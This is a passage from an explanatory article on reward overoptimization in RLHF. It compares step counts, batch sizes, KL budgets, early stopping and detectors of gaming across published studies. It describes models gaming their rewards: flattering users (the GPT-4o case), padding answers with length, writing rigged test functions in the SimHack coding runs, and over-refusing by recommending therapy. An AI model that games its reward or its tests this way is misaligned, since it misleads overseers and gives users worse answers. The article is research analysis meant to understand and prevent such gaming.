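Their result supports Karpathy's number but not his explanation for it. He predicted that quality would drop sharply by 1,000 updates. They didn't train that long, so a sharp drop might have come after 400 steps, but nothing they reported suggests that one was near.

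A reward plateau can also come from the training setup. With a KL penalty in the objective, a policy close to the optimum has little left to gain. Singhal and colleagues also capped answers during training at 156 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD. When a policy's reward rises mainly because its answers get longer, a length cap limits the reward too. Removing the cap might have let the reward climb again, but through drift toward longer answers rather than better quality.

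One of their side experiments looks more like gaming. They trained a policy against a harmlessness reward model that did not favor long answers. The outputs did not get longer, but they "started to look strange eventually". The researchers did not report how many steps this took, and they concluded that harmlessness has shallow features of its own that a policy can exploit.

### Newer work on telling the forms apart

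Researchers still don't use these terms consistently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, divides the subject into verbosity, sycophancy, fabricated reasoning and overoptimization. The first three are behaviors visible in an answer, while overoptimization usually refers to a stage of training that can produce any of them. According to the survey, the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, especially length.

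The taxonomy in *HARVE* (2026) covers drift in more detail. It includes answers with invented sources, legal arguments padded with Latin maxims, reasoning bent toward the user's preferred outcome, disclaimers in place of an answer, and fluent answers to the wrong question. All of these are readable, and a careless labeler might approve many of them. The taxonomy has no separate category for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues sort earlier attacks on reward models by whether the text is readable, which is nearly the same as the split between collapse and drift.

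Other researchers look for gaming inside the networks. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each answer into a short internal summary that keeps mainly what predicts human preference. They compared summaries of the policy's answers with summaries of the starting model's answers. When GPT-4 had labeled an answer as gaming, its summary lay far outside the usual range. They checked this pattern on four language models and 15 datasets.

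Their monitor measures the share of answers that are outliers at a chosen threshold. At a 1 percent threshold, about one answer in 100 should be an outlier even in a healthy run, so a rising share is a warning. The test should detect collapse well, since gibberish is unlike anything the starting model writes. It seems less suited to mild drift, where the policy uses one of the starting model's ordinary habits more often.

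*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a policy exploited a reward model that had accidentally learned to overrate apologies. The policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, differed clearly between apologetic and normal answers when compared in groups of eight. But the hidden states for the same answer also changed a great deal during training, so a detector fitted early in a run might not work later.

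### GPT-4o in April 2025

Lambert opens his lecture on overoptimization with the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The episode was a clear case of drift, but it is weak evidence that long runs go wrong.

OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as overly flattering or agreeable. A longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The reward based on users' ratings was only one of these changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

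Lambert blames the user-feedback reward and suspects reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI is more cautious. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change may have played a part.

A change in the mix of rewards can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering answer earns −1 from the main reward and +2 from user feedback. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight, the total is −0.4, and training discourages flattery. At 60 percent, the total is +0.2, and training encourages it from the first step. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights. But such a change doesn't require a long run or a flaw in a neural network.

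Whether the update counts as gaming depends on what OpenAI wanted the reward to measure. Users may really have liked being flattered, in which case the feedback reward measured their approval correctly. But OpenAI also wanted answers to follow its published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy, and by that standard quality fell while the reward rose.

The update passed user trials that were partly measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward came from the same kind of rating, so the trials were not independent of the training. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update despite some expert testers' doubts because users had responded well.

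The post-mortem does not give the number of training steps or suggest that the run was too long. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' judgment and let behavior problems block a release. A shorter run with the same rewards would probably have produced milder flattery that was harder for testers to notice.

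## What "a few hundred steps" measures

Singhal and colleagues' runs levelled off within 200 steps, Zheng and colleagues kept one run stable for 10,000, and Karpathy's limits range from 10 steps to a few thousand. These figures are hard to compare because a step has no fixed size. Each team decides how many answers go into a step, how often the weights change during it and how far each change moves the policy.

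### The settings behind a step

The batch is the set of answers the policy writes in one step. Its size is the number of prompts times the number of rollouts (sampled answers) per prompt, so 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each give a batch of 1,024. A larger batch averages out more of the random variation between answers, so the update points more reliably toward higher reward. It also produces rare exploits in fewer steps. The invented fragment that appeared once in 156 steps with a batch of 64 would appear about once in 10 steps with a batch of 1,024.

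The number of rollouts per prompt matters most in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many teams now use instead of PPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. With more rollouts, an exploit is more likely to appear alongside ordinary answers, and the update then reinforces it because it outscores them.

After the grader scores a batch, the team can split it into mini-batches and update the weights after each one. The team can also go through the whole batch several times, each called an inner pass or epoch. In *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, each step uses 256 prompts with 8 answers each, or 2,048 answers. Mini-batches of 64 give 32 weight updates per step, so the 40-step run had 1,280 updates.

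Karpathy's limits for LLM judges and for reward models could differ partly because he counted steps differently. If each of his 10 or 20 steps against an LLM judge included 32 weight updates, the total would be 320 or 640 updates. He did not say what he counted as a step in either case.

More inner updates can also break a run by themselves. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. In early runs with 2 to 16 updates per batch, the variety of the policy's word choices either collapsed toward zero or kept growing. With a single update per batch, both failures receded and training stayed stable for hundreds of steps. The failures also occurred when a fixed check supplied the reward, so, like the collapses in Lambert's TMax runs, they are not by themselves evidence of a gamed reward model.

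The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) covers a variant of RLHF that rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied, whereas standard RLHF penalizes it for moving away from the starting model. With a policy of 6.9 billion parameters, the variant was stable at a learning rate of 0.0000001 but overoptimized at 0.000001. Standard RLHF stayed stable at the higher rate. The researchers ran each setting once, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a step limit learned at one rate would be a poor guide at the other.

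### Trading batch size against steps

Steps and batch size can partly substitute for each other. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent worked out how much of one can replace the other. They consider it inappropriate to compare runs at equal numbers of updates, because the run with the larger batch has by then learned from more answers.

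In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using batches of 512 to 32,768 answers and one weight update per batch. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large got twice the learning rate. For batches of 512 to 8,192 answers, accuracy plotted against the total number of answers followed nearly the same curve. Training on 160,000 answers therefore gave roughly the same accuracy whether it took about 312 steps of 512 answers or about 20 steps of 8,192.

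The equivalence did not hold for the two largest batches, and it depended on adjusting the learning rate. When the team doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67 percent more answers to reach the same accuracy. Dividing a batch into 64 prompts with 16 answers each gave much the same curve as 128 prompts with 8.

These runs measured how fast accuracy improved on mathematics, not when a policy starts to game a reward model. There is some reason to expect that point to depend on the number of answers too, since a policy can only learn an exploit that it has sampled, but the Tencent experiments do not test this.

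### Published runs converted to answers

Multiplying steps by answers per step puts published runs on a common scale. Four of the runs below need a little background.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (*It Takes Two*, 2024) paired ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter policy with ten reward models and trained them on questions from Stack Exchange. Every pairing ran for 200 steps of 32 answers, although the reward models had been trained on anywhere from zero to 100,000 comparisons. The run length therefore doesn't show when any particular reward model began to fail. Even the best reward model disagreed with human annotators on about 40 percent of 1,000 pairs of answers sampled from the policies before reinforcement learning, so there were errors to exploit from the first step.

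Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, tested their open-source training software on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used 80,000 prompts in batches of 1,024. If each prompt came up once, the run had about 78 batches, or 625 weight updates with mini-batches of 128. The learned reward rose steadily, KL divergence stayed stable, and GPT-4 rated the result above the supervised model in 63.5 percent of comparisons on 160 prompts.

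OpenAI trained the InstructGPT policies for 256,000 episodes, each a single answer to one prompt, so each of the 31,000 prompts came up roughly eight times. Each batch held 512 episodes, split into eight mini-batches, and training went through each batch once. Every update also used ordinary pretraining text to keep the policy from losing other skills, so reinforcement learning was only part of each step.

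*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), a paper mainly about a way of editing a model's behavior, includes a more recent PPO run with a learned reward model. The run used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public preference data.

| Run | Task | Answers per step | Steps | Answers in total | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Customers' prompts | 512 | 256,000 / 512 = 500 | 256,000 | 500 × 8 = 4,000 |
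| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Stack Exchange questions | 32 | 200 | 200 × 32 = 6,400 | 200 or more |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | General chat | 1,024 | 80,000 / 1,024 ≈ 78 | 80,000 | 80,000 / 128 = 625 |
| *Token Hidden Reward*, 2025 | Mathematics | 2,048 | 40 | 40 × 2,048 = 81,920 | 40 × 32 = 1,280 |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 256 | 419 to 422 | × 256 ≈ 107,000 to 108,000 | 419 or more |
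| Li and colleagues (Luxembourg), 2026 | Mathematics, with a learned grader | 1,024 | 310 to 378 | × 1,024 ≈ 317,000 to 387,000 | 310 to 378 |

All but *Token Hidden Reward* used a learned grader. Across those five, step counts differ by a factor of about six and answer counts by a factor of 60. OpenRLHF's run had the fewest steps but sampled more than 12 times as many answers as the 200-step runs of Lu and colleagues. A practitioner could fairly say four of the five lasted "a few hundred steps".

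Answers are not a uniform unit either. The 2026 run on Anthropic's data capped answers at 256 tokens, while the Luxembourg runs allowed 5,120.

The table lists the run lengths that teams chose, which are only weak evidence of where gaming begins. When OpenAI doubled InstructGPT's run to 512,000 episodes, or 1,000 steps, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, scores fell on public benchmarks such as reading comprehension. The reward model was not meant to measure the skills those benchmarks test, so the drop shows that longer training hurt those skills, but not that the policy had gamed its reward.

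In the Luxembourg runs, the step count was a poor guide to whether the policy would game the reward, even with the same grader. The grader was a critic, a network that estimates whether an unfinished answer will turn out correct. The team froze it and used its score, corrected for a bias against long answers, as the reward. In runs of 87 to 257 steps, accuracy rose above that of a policy trained on known answers and then fell back. When the team reduced the same score to a pass or a fail, the policy could no longer gain by pushing the score higher, and runs of 310 to 378 steps matched the policy trained on known answers.

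### How far the onset of gaming moves

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured when gaming began across 325 runs. The reward came from tests on program code, not a learned grader, so the results give no step count for reward models. They do show how much the onset depends on the training recipe and on chance.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, using GRPO and 33 recipes. The runs averaged 232 steps, with a default of 256 answers per step. Together they took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced more than 19.3 million answers.

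Each run had a deliberate loophole. In most, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the policy's code, but did not show the function. The policy could write its own version, and it earned full reward if its code passed either the real tests or its own version. In the other 20 runs, the code only had to pass the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy could write those answers directly into the program.

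#### Detecting the hacks

A program labeled every answer as correct, a hack or neither, using tests the policy never saw. In the first setup, an answer counted as a hack if the policy's own test function passed code that failed the real tests. It also counted if that function was rigged (for instance, if it accepted a placeholder that always returns 0), even when the code worked. In the second setup, a hack had to pass every printed example and fail every hidden test. This strict rule excludes half-working solutions that happen to fit the examples.

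Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. If a run never reached that threshold, they recorded its final step as the onset. This is a late marker, since by then the policy has already been learning from hacks for some time.

#### Recipe

A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the problems moved the onset even when the starting policy stayed the same.

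Onset came at an earlier step when the policy wrote more answers to each prompt, and the researchers think that more sampling finds a rare hack sooner. But a recipe with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many answers per step as the default of 16, so the policy needed fewer answers to learn the hack only if onset came in less than a quarter of the steps.

The order of the training problems had a large effect on when hacking began. The common choice of starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many alternatives. The researchers suggest that this bunches hard problems late in the run, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks. Using the same problems, four hand-designed orderings delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard ones. At that average, a recipe that was safe for 100 steps would be safe for nearly 200, with no change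 to the reward. The hand-designed orderings also had 4.7 percent higher accuracy without hacking, in relative terms, measured before onset.

#### Chance

The team ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model, using different random seeds. They split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and checked how well one group's median onset predicted the other's. The average error was 23.5 percent, and it reached 44.5 percent for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last.

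The recipe with the lowest learning rate of the eight shows an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all of them were assigned the same final step. The average error for the other seven is 26.9 percent. If five runs of a recipe put onset at 200 steps, five more could easily put it at 150 or 250. A practitioner recalling when a run went wrong is often relying on a single run.

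#### Predicting onset

SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset before a team commits to a full run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy's answer will be correct, a hack or neither. At each simulated step, it draws answers from those probabilities and then updates them. Under the update rule, a rewarded hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fitted the rule to ten real runs of the smaller model, then simulated 100 runs of the larger model for each of the eight recipes.

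| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty score for the early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator can beat real runs because five runs are a small and noisy sample. It also takes less compute. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model used about 49. Leaving out the recipe with zero error raises the simulator's average error from 11.3 to 12.9 percent.

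The last row matters most to a cautious team. It covers predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and the simulator's predictions are barely better than those from five real runs. Deng and colleagues also fitted and tested the simulator on problems from the same pool, so a team with a new set of tasks would need new reference runs.

### What two teams can compare

Two teams can usefully compare how many answers their policies sampled before quality fell if they used similar policies, graders and tasks, and if they report the batch size, updates per batch and learning rate. Evidence from Li and colleagues at Tencent supports comparing runs by answers sampled for batches of up to 8,192 answers, but only for gains in accuracy. Teams also have to allow for chance, which moved the median onset by about a quarter in the coding runs.

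Step counts alone can't be compared across runs because batch sizes differ. Karpathy's "few hundred/thousand" steps could mean 9,600 answers (300 steps of 32) or about 3.1 million (3,000 steps of 1,024). His pelican example has a million jokes per update, about a thousand times the largest batch among the learned-grader runs in the table. InstructGPT's 500 steps fall within his range, though he did not link his figure to any recipe.

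Within one team, a rule such as "stop after 300 steps" can work well while the recipe stays the same. It becomes unreliable when someone doubles the batch size or raises the learning rate, which is one reason to track how far the policy has moved, for example by KL divergence, as well as the number of steps.

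## Early stopping and KL budgets in practice

A team that tracks KL divergence can set a budget, or limit, on how much of it a run may accumulate. This works only if quality peaks at a KL divergence the team can predict. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have tested whether it does, using human ratings, a second reward model and a simulated judge.

### Estimating KL divergence during a run

The exact KL divergence is an average over every answer the policy could write, which is too many to list. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual estimate, the average log-ratio over the answers the policy wrote during training. The estimate is in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

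In this invented batch, the estimate is 10 nats:

| Answer | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the starting model | Difference | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −55 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −52 | −60 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −38 | −58 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −61 | −58 | −3 | −0.15 |
| Average | | | 10 | 0.50 |

The policy is less likely than the starting model to write answer 4, so its penalty becomes a small bonus. Small batches give noisy estimates, and without answer 3, this estimate would be 6.7.

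KL divergence adds up over tokens, so the same total means different things for short and long answers. In the Reddit experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, summaries had a limit of 48 tokens, and a divergence of 19 nats was about 0.4 nats per token. Spread over a 500-token chat answer, the same divergence would be about 0.04 nats per token, a much subtler change. A KL budget from a summarization project is therefore a poor guide for a chatbot.

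The KL estimate is also an average over what the policy writes now, so it barely reflects the answers the policy has stopped writing. A policy can therefore lose nearly all its variety within a modest KL budget. For example, if the starting model would choose evenly among 1,000 answers to a prompt and the policy always gives the same one, the divergence is only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats.

### A penalty or a stopping point

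Practitioners usually limit KL divergence with a penalty in the objective. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) still uses the same form of this penalty as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The alternative is to set the penalty at or near zero and stop the run when the KL divergence reaches a chosen value.

A penalty controls the distance only indirectly. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting model against the same reward model, changing only the coefficient:

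| β | KL divergence reached, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β multiplied the KL divergence by five. Bai and colleagues found a relation that partly explains this. For much of training, the learned reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the reward is c√KL, the penalized objective is c√KL − β × KL, which peaks at √KL = c/(2β). Halving β should then quadruple the KL divergence, which is close to the observed increase.

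KL coefficients do not carry over between projects, because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Their KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, which kept the penalty below 0.1, and they suspected that it was unnecessary. In the final 1.3-billion-parameter model by Stiennon and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.05 and a divergence of 18 nats gave a penalty of 0.9.

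A KL budget avoids the problem of scale, but someone has to monitor the divergence during the run. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reached 5 nats after 100 steps would reach 20 after 200 and 45 after 300, so the third hundred steps would use more of the budget than the first two hundred. With a strong enough penalty, the divergence levelled off, and a team could leave the run going without exceeding its budget.

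### What practitioners watch on the KL curve

Lambert writes in his textbook that researchers track KL divergence closely and use it to compare how much different runs change the model. A very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. This fits the collapse that Zheng and colleagues recorded in a 7-billion-parameter model, where KL divergence rose as human preference fell.

The shape of the reward curve is less informative than it looks. Bai and colleagues found that learned reward was nearly linear in the square root of KL divergence. Their explanation is that for small changes to a policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and KL divergence in proportion to its square. They hoped that such regularities might help detect unexpected behavior during training.

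Gao and colleagues saw learned reward keep rising roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence at distances where the gold reward was falling, so a straight line does not mean that the answers are still improving. The KL curve shows how far the policy has moved, and only a separate measure of quality can show whether the move improved the answers.

### Human ratings at increasing distances

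Stiennon and colleagues got that separate measure from human labelers. They trained policies with different penalties against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. The labelers compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences.

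The published samples come from a policy at 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was roughly 180 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The others follow nearly the same template, with someone "stubbornly" doing something, a string of question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing "pls" or "pls halp".

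Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but still reflecting the rough gist of each post. The samples are more like the fixed patterns Zheng and colleagues saw than Karpathy's endless "the".

The cry for help at the end may come from the training set, where about two thirds of the posts were about relationships and many of these asked for advice. The team tested its reward models on posts from a subreddit for embarrassing stories, where posters do not want advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end in about two thirds of cases, and a 6.7-billion-parameter one in about a quarter. A team could have found this bias before any reinforcement learning, and a long run would have amplified it.

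With the team's usual KL penalty, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The team trained this policy and a larger one on a million summaries each, in batches of 512 and 256, or about 1,950 and 3,900 steps. Both ended less than 20 nats from their starting points. A policy can therefore end up better than it started after thousands of steps against a learned reward, if something keeps it close to its starting point. The ratings do not show how many of those steps helped.

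### A second reward model at Anthropic

Human ratings at every stage are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper test, using the split of the comparison data that Lambert describes. They fitted a "train" preference model (their name for a reward model) to one half of the comparisons and a "test" model to the other. They then trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second to score its answers. They repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

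The two scores agreed early in every run, but later the test model gave the lower score. In the main example, they stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. At InstructGPT's 512 answers per step, that would be about 290 steps, close to Karpathy's "few hundred". Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The separation shows that the train model has started to score answers too highly. The answers may still be improving at that stage, but by less than the score suggests. Each model also learned from only half of the data, and a reward model trained on all of it would probably have stayed reliable for longer. On the other hand, both models may share errors, so Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

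They also had crowdworkers compare policy snapshots from different points in a run. The policies improved significantly during training, but less than the preference models predicted.

#### One run, two stopping points

In an earlier stage of the project, some policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, a problem that no single stopping point can solve. If a user mentioned being even slightly upset, these policies recommended therapy.

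Bai and colleagues found that one 52-billion-parameter policy scored at the extreme upper end of the preference model's training data on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but well inside the usual range on requests for help. They concluded that they had overoptimized the policy for harmlessness and probably underoptimized it for helpfulness.

Stopping earlier would have reduced the first fault but worsened the second. The team instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly fixed the problem. The underlying cause was that crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two replies. Their comparisons taught the preference model what to avoid but included few good replies to harmful requests.

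### A formula for the peak

Gao and colleagues wanted a curve precise enough to predict where quality peaks, which would have taken far more human ratings than they could afford. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those judgments. They then used PPO to train policies with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, without a KL penalty in nearly all experiments.

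For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

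The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. Differentiating gives a slope of α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The best distance is therefore

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is β times d. The whole gain is gone at exp(α/β), which is *e*, or about 2.7, times as far.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

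| KL divergence, in nats | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

The curve is broad near its peak, so a team doesn't need to find the exact peak. A run that stops at half the best KL divergence keeps 95 percent of the possible gain, and one that goes to twice the best keeps 92 percent. These percentages are the same for any α and β, because the curve always has the same shape relative to its peak. A team that is unsure where the peak is loses less of the gain by stopping too early than by stopping too late by the same factor.

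The formula can also be expressed in training steps. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If quality peaks at 300 steps, a run of 150 would achieve 85 percent of the maximum gain, a run of 600 would retain 61 percent, and the policy would return to its starting quality at about 815. This is close to Karpathy's description of gains over a few hundred updates and nonsense by 1,000. But the 300-step peak is an assumption, and the formula describes a steady decline rather than a sudden collapse.

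#### How far to trust the curve

The formula describes an average over many prompts, and individual answers vary a lot. In one example, the policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked the answers. The top-ranked of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The top-ranked of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model.

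That example uses best-of-N sampling, for which the researchers fitted a different formula. They chose the formula from data for up to 1,000 attempts, then ran 60,000 and found that it still held. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The simulated judge is a larger limitation. A gold model and a proxy with similar designs may share blind spots that a person would not have. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues consider this omission their main limitation.

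The formula seems to apply beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods related to direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments of the answers to measure quality. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

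#### Reward model, data and policy size

In the formula, the benefit of a larger reward model appears in β. Gao and colleagues could keep α constant across proxy sizes while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example above, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.35 is enough to move the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raise the best possible gain by a quarter.

More comparison data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, while going over the same data four times did not improve it.

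Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes and found that size made less difference than they expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy's KL divergence increased less over the same number of steps, so a KL budget would transfer between the two better than a step limit would.

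A KL budget does not transfer between training methods because, as Schulman said in his talk, PPO uses KL divergence less efficiently than best-of-N sampling. Stiennon and colleagues had found earlier that, at the same average learned reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods as similar in quality, but that the PPO policy was further from its starting point.

### Does a penalty do more than stopping early?

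Lambert's textbook says that "a higher KL penalty will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", although the run may need more steps to get there. Gao and colleagues instead found that the gold reward depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached, whatever the penalty. They tested several penalties, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on quality as stopping early.

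At any given distance, the penalized policies earned more *learned* reward but no more gold reward. The gap between the two was therefore larger with a penalty, which is the opposite of what Lambert's sentence predicts. The extra learned reward makes sense if some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward. A penalty would discourage those changes, so the policy would get more learned reward for each nat.

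Lambert cites no experiment for his version. It would be correct for runs compared at the same number of *steps*, because a penalized policy has then moved less and had less chance to exploit the reward model. This reading also fits the PPO recipe that Zheng and colleagues kept stable for 10,000 steps with a penalty of 0.05. Their run lasted longer, but they did not show that its answers were better than those of an unpenalized policy at the same distance.

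The evidence favors Gao and colleagues, though not conclusively. They warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which slows the growth of KL divergence, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Singhal and colleagues did find that some of their policies got worse without a penalty, and no one in these studies repeated the comparison with human judges. Until someone does, a team choosing between a penalty and early stopping has little reason to expect better answers from one than the other. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point without supervision, and early stopping saves computing time.

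### How teams have ended their runs

Few published recipes rely on stopping a run once at the right time. Bai and colleagues cut some runs short when training became unstable, which happened more often with smaller models. For their main policies, they repeated a cycle roughly every week. They trained the best policy they could, collected crowdworkers' comparisons of several snapshots of it, added these to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch.

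They tested whether this helped by training two policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only the original data, and the other used an even mixture of original and newer data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes a similar process at Meta, with five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and reward models that improved as new human comparisons arrived. Through RLHF-V4, the team used only rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate the best of N sampled responses. After that, it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model.

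Rejection sampling has a built-in KL limit. Choosing the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, regardless of how the reward model scores them. For N = 100, the largest value the team plotted, this is 3.6 nats, so a policy that imitated the choices perfectly would move no further than that in one round. Even a badly flawed reward model could choose only from answers the policy already gives.

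Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated rounds are worth. If a team covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is the same as adding up *k* separate runs of length d/k, so the best total distance and the gain are both *k* times those of a single run. On this calculation, each refit of the reward model adds as much gain as another complete run.

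That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes every new reward model is as good as the last. Bai and colleagues found that their final preference model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74 percent accuracy on the original data, 70 percent on answers selected by an earlier preference model, and 67 percent on answers from the updated policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so later rounds should add less than earlier ones.

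#### Stopping when a detector raises the alarm

A team could also use the outlier monitor by Miao and colleagues to decide when to stop. It could end the run when the share of outliers rises, or go back to the last checkpoint before the rise. Unlike a KL limit, this rule responds only to answers that the reward model represents as unusual.

The evidence for the monitor is only as reliable as the GPT-4 labels Miao and colleagues checked it against. If GPT-4 is also biased toward long or flattering answers, it will not label them as gaming, and a detector that misses them will look accurate.

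### What a stopping rule can miss

Each rule responds to some kinds of gaming and overlooks others.

| Signal for stopping | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | Nothing in particular | Gaming that starts before the limit |
| KL budget | Text far from the starting model's | Changes that use little KL divergence, such as extra length |
| Learned reward on new prompts | A plateau in the reward | Every error in the reward model |
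| Second reward model | Errors specific to one set of comparisons | Biases common to both sets |
| Fresh human ratings | Answers that people dislike | Habits that people like but should not |
| Benchmark scores | Loss of skills such as reading comprehension | Worse open-ended writing |
| Outlier detector | Answers unlike the starting model's | More frequent use of its ordinary habits |

Benchmark scores can also fall without any gaming, as may have happened in InstructGPT's longer run.

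Even a run that stops in time may have gamed its reward a little. At Stiennon and colleagues' usual KL penalty, differences in length explained about a third of their 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over the supervised model. People still preferred its summaries after a correction for length, so the policy had improved. Annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of 37,120 rated answers, scored verbosity separately from helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. A team that rates its checkpoints this way can tell whether answers are getting better or only longer.

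Readers can learn very little about gaming from the stopping point alone. A team that stops at 300 steps may have seen nonsense at 400, or the reward may have levelled off, or the team may have run out of compute time. If quality had not yet started to fall, nobody knows when it would have. To find out, the team would have to train past its chosen stopping point and pay people to rate the results. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy once.

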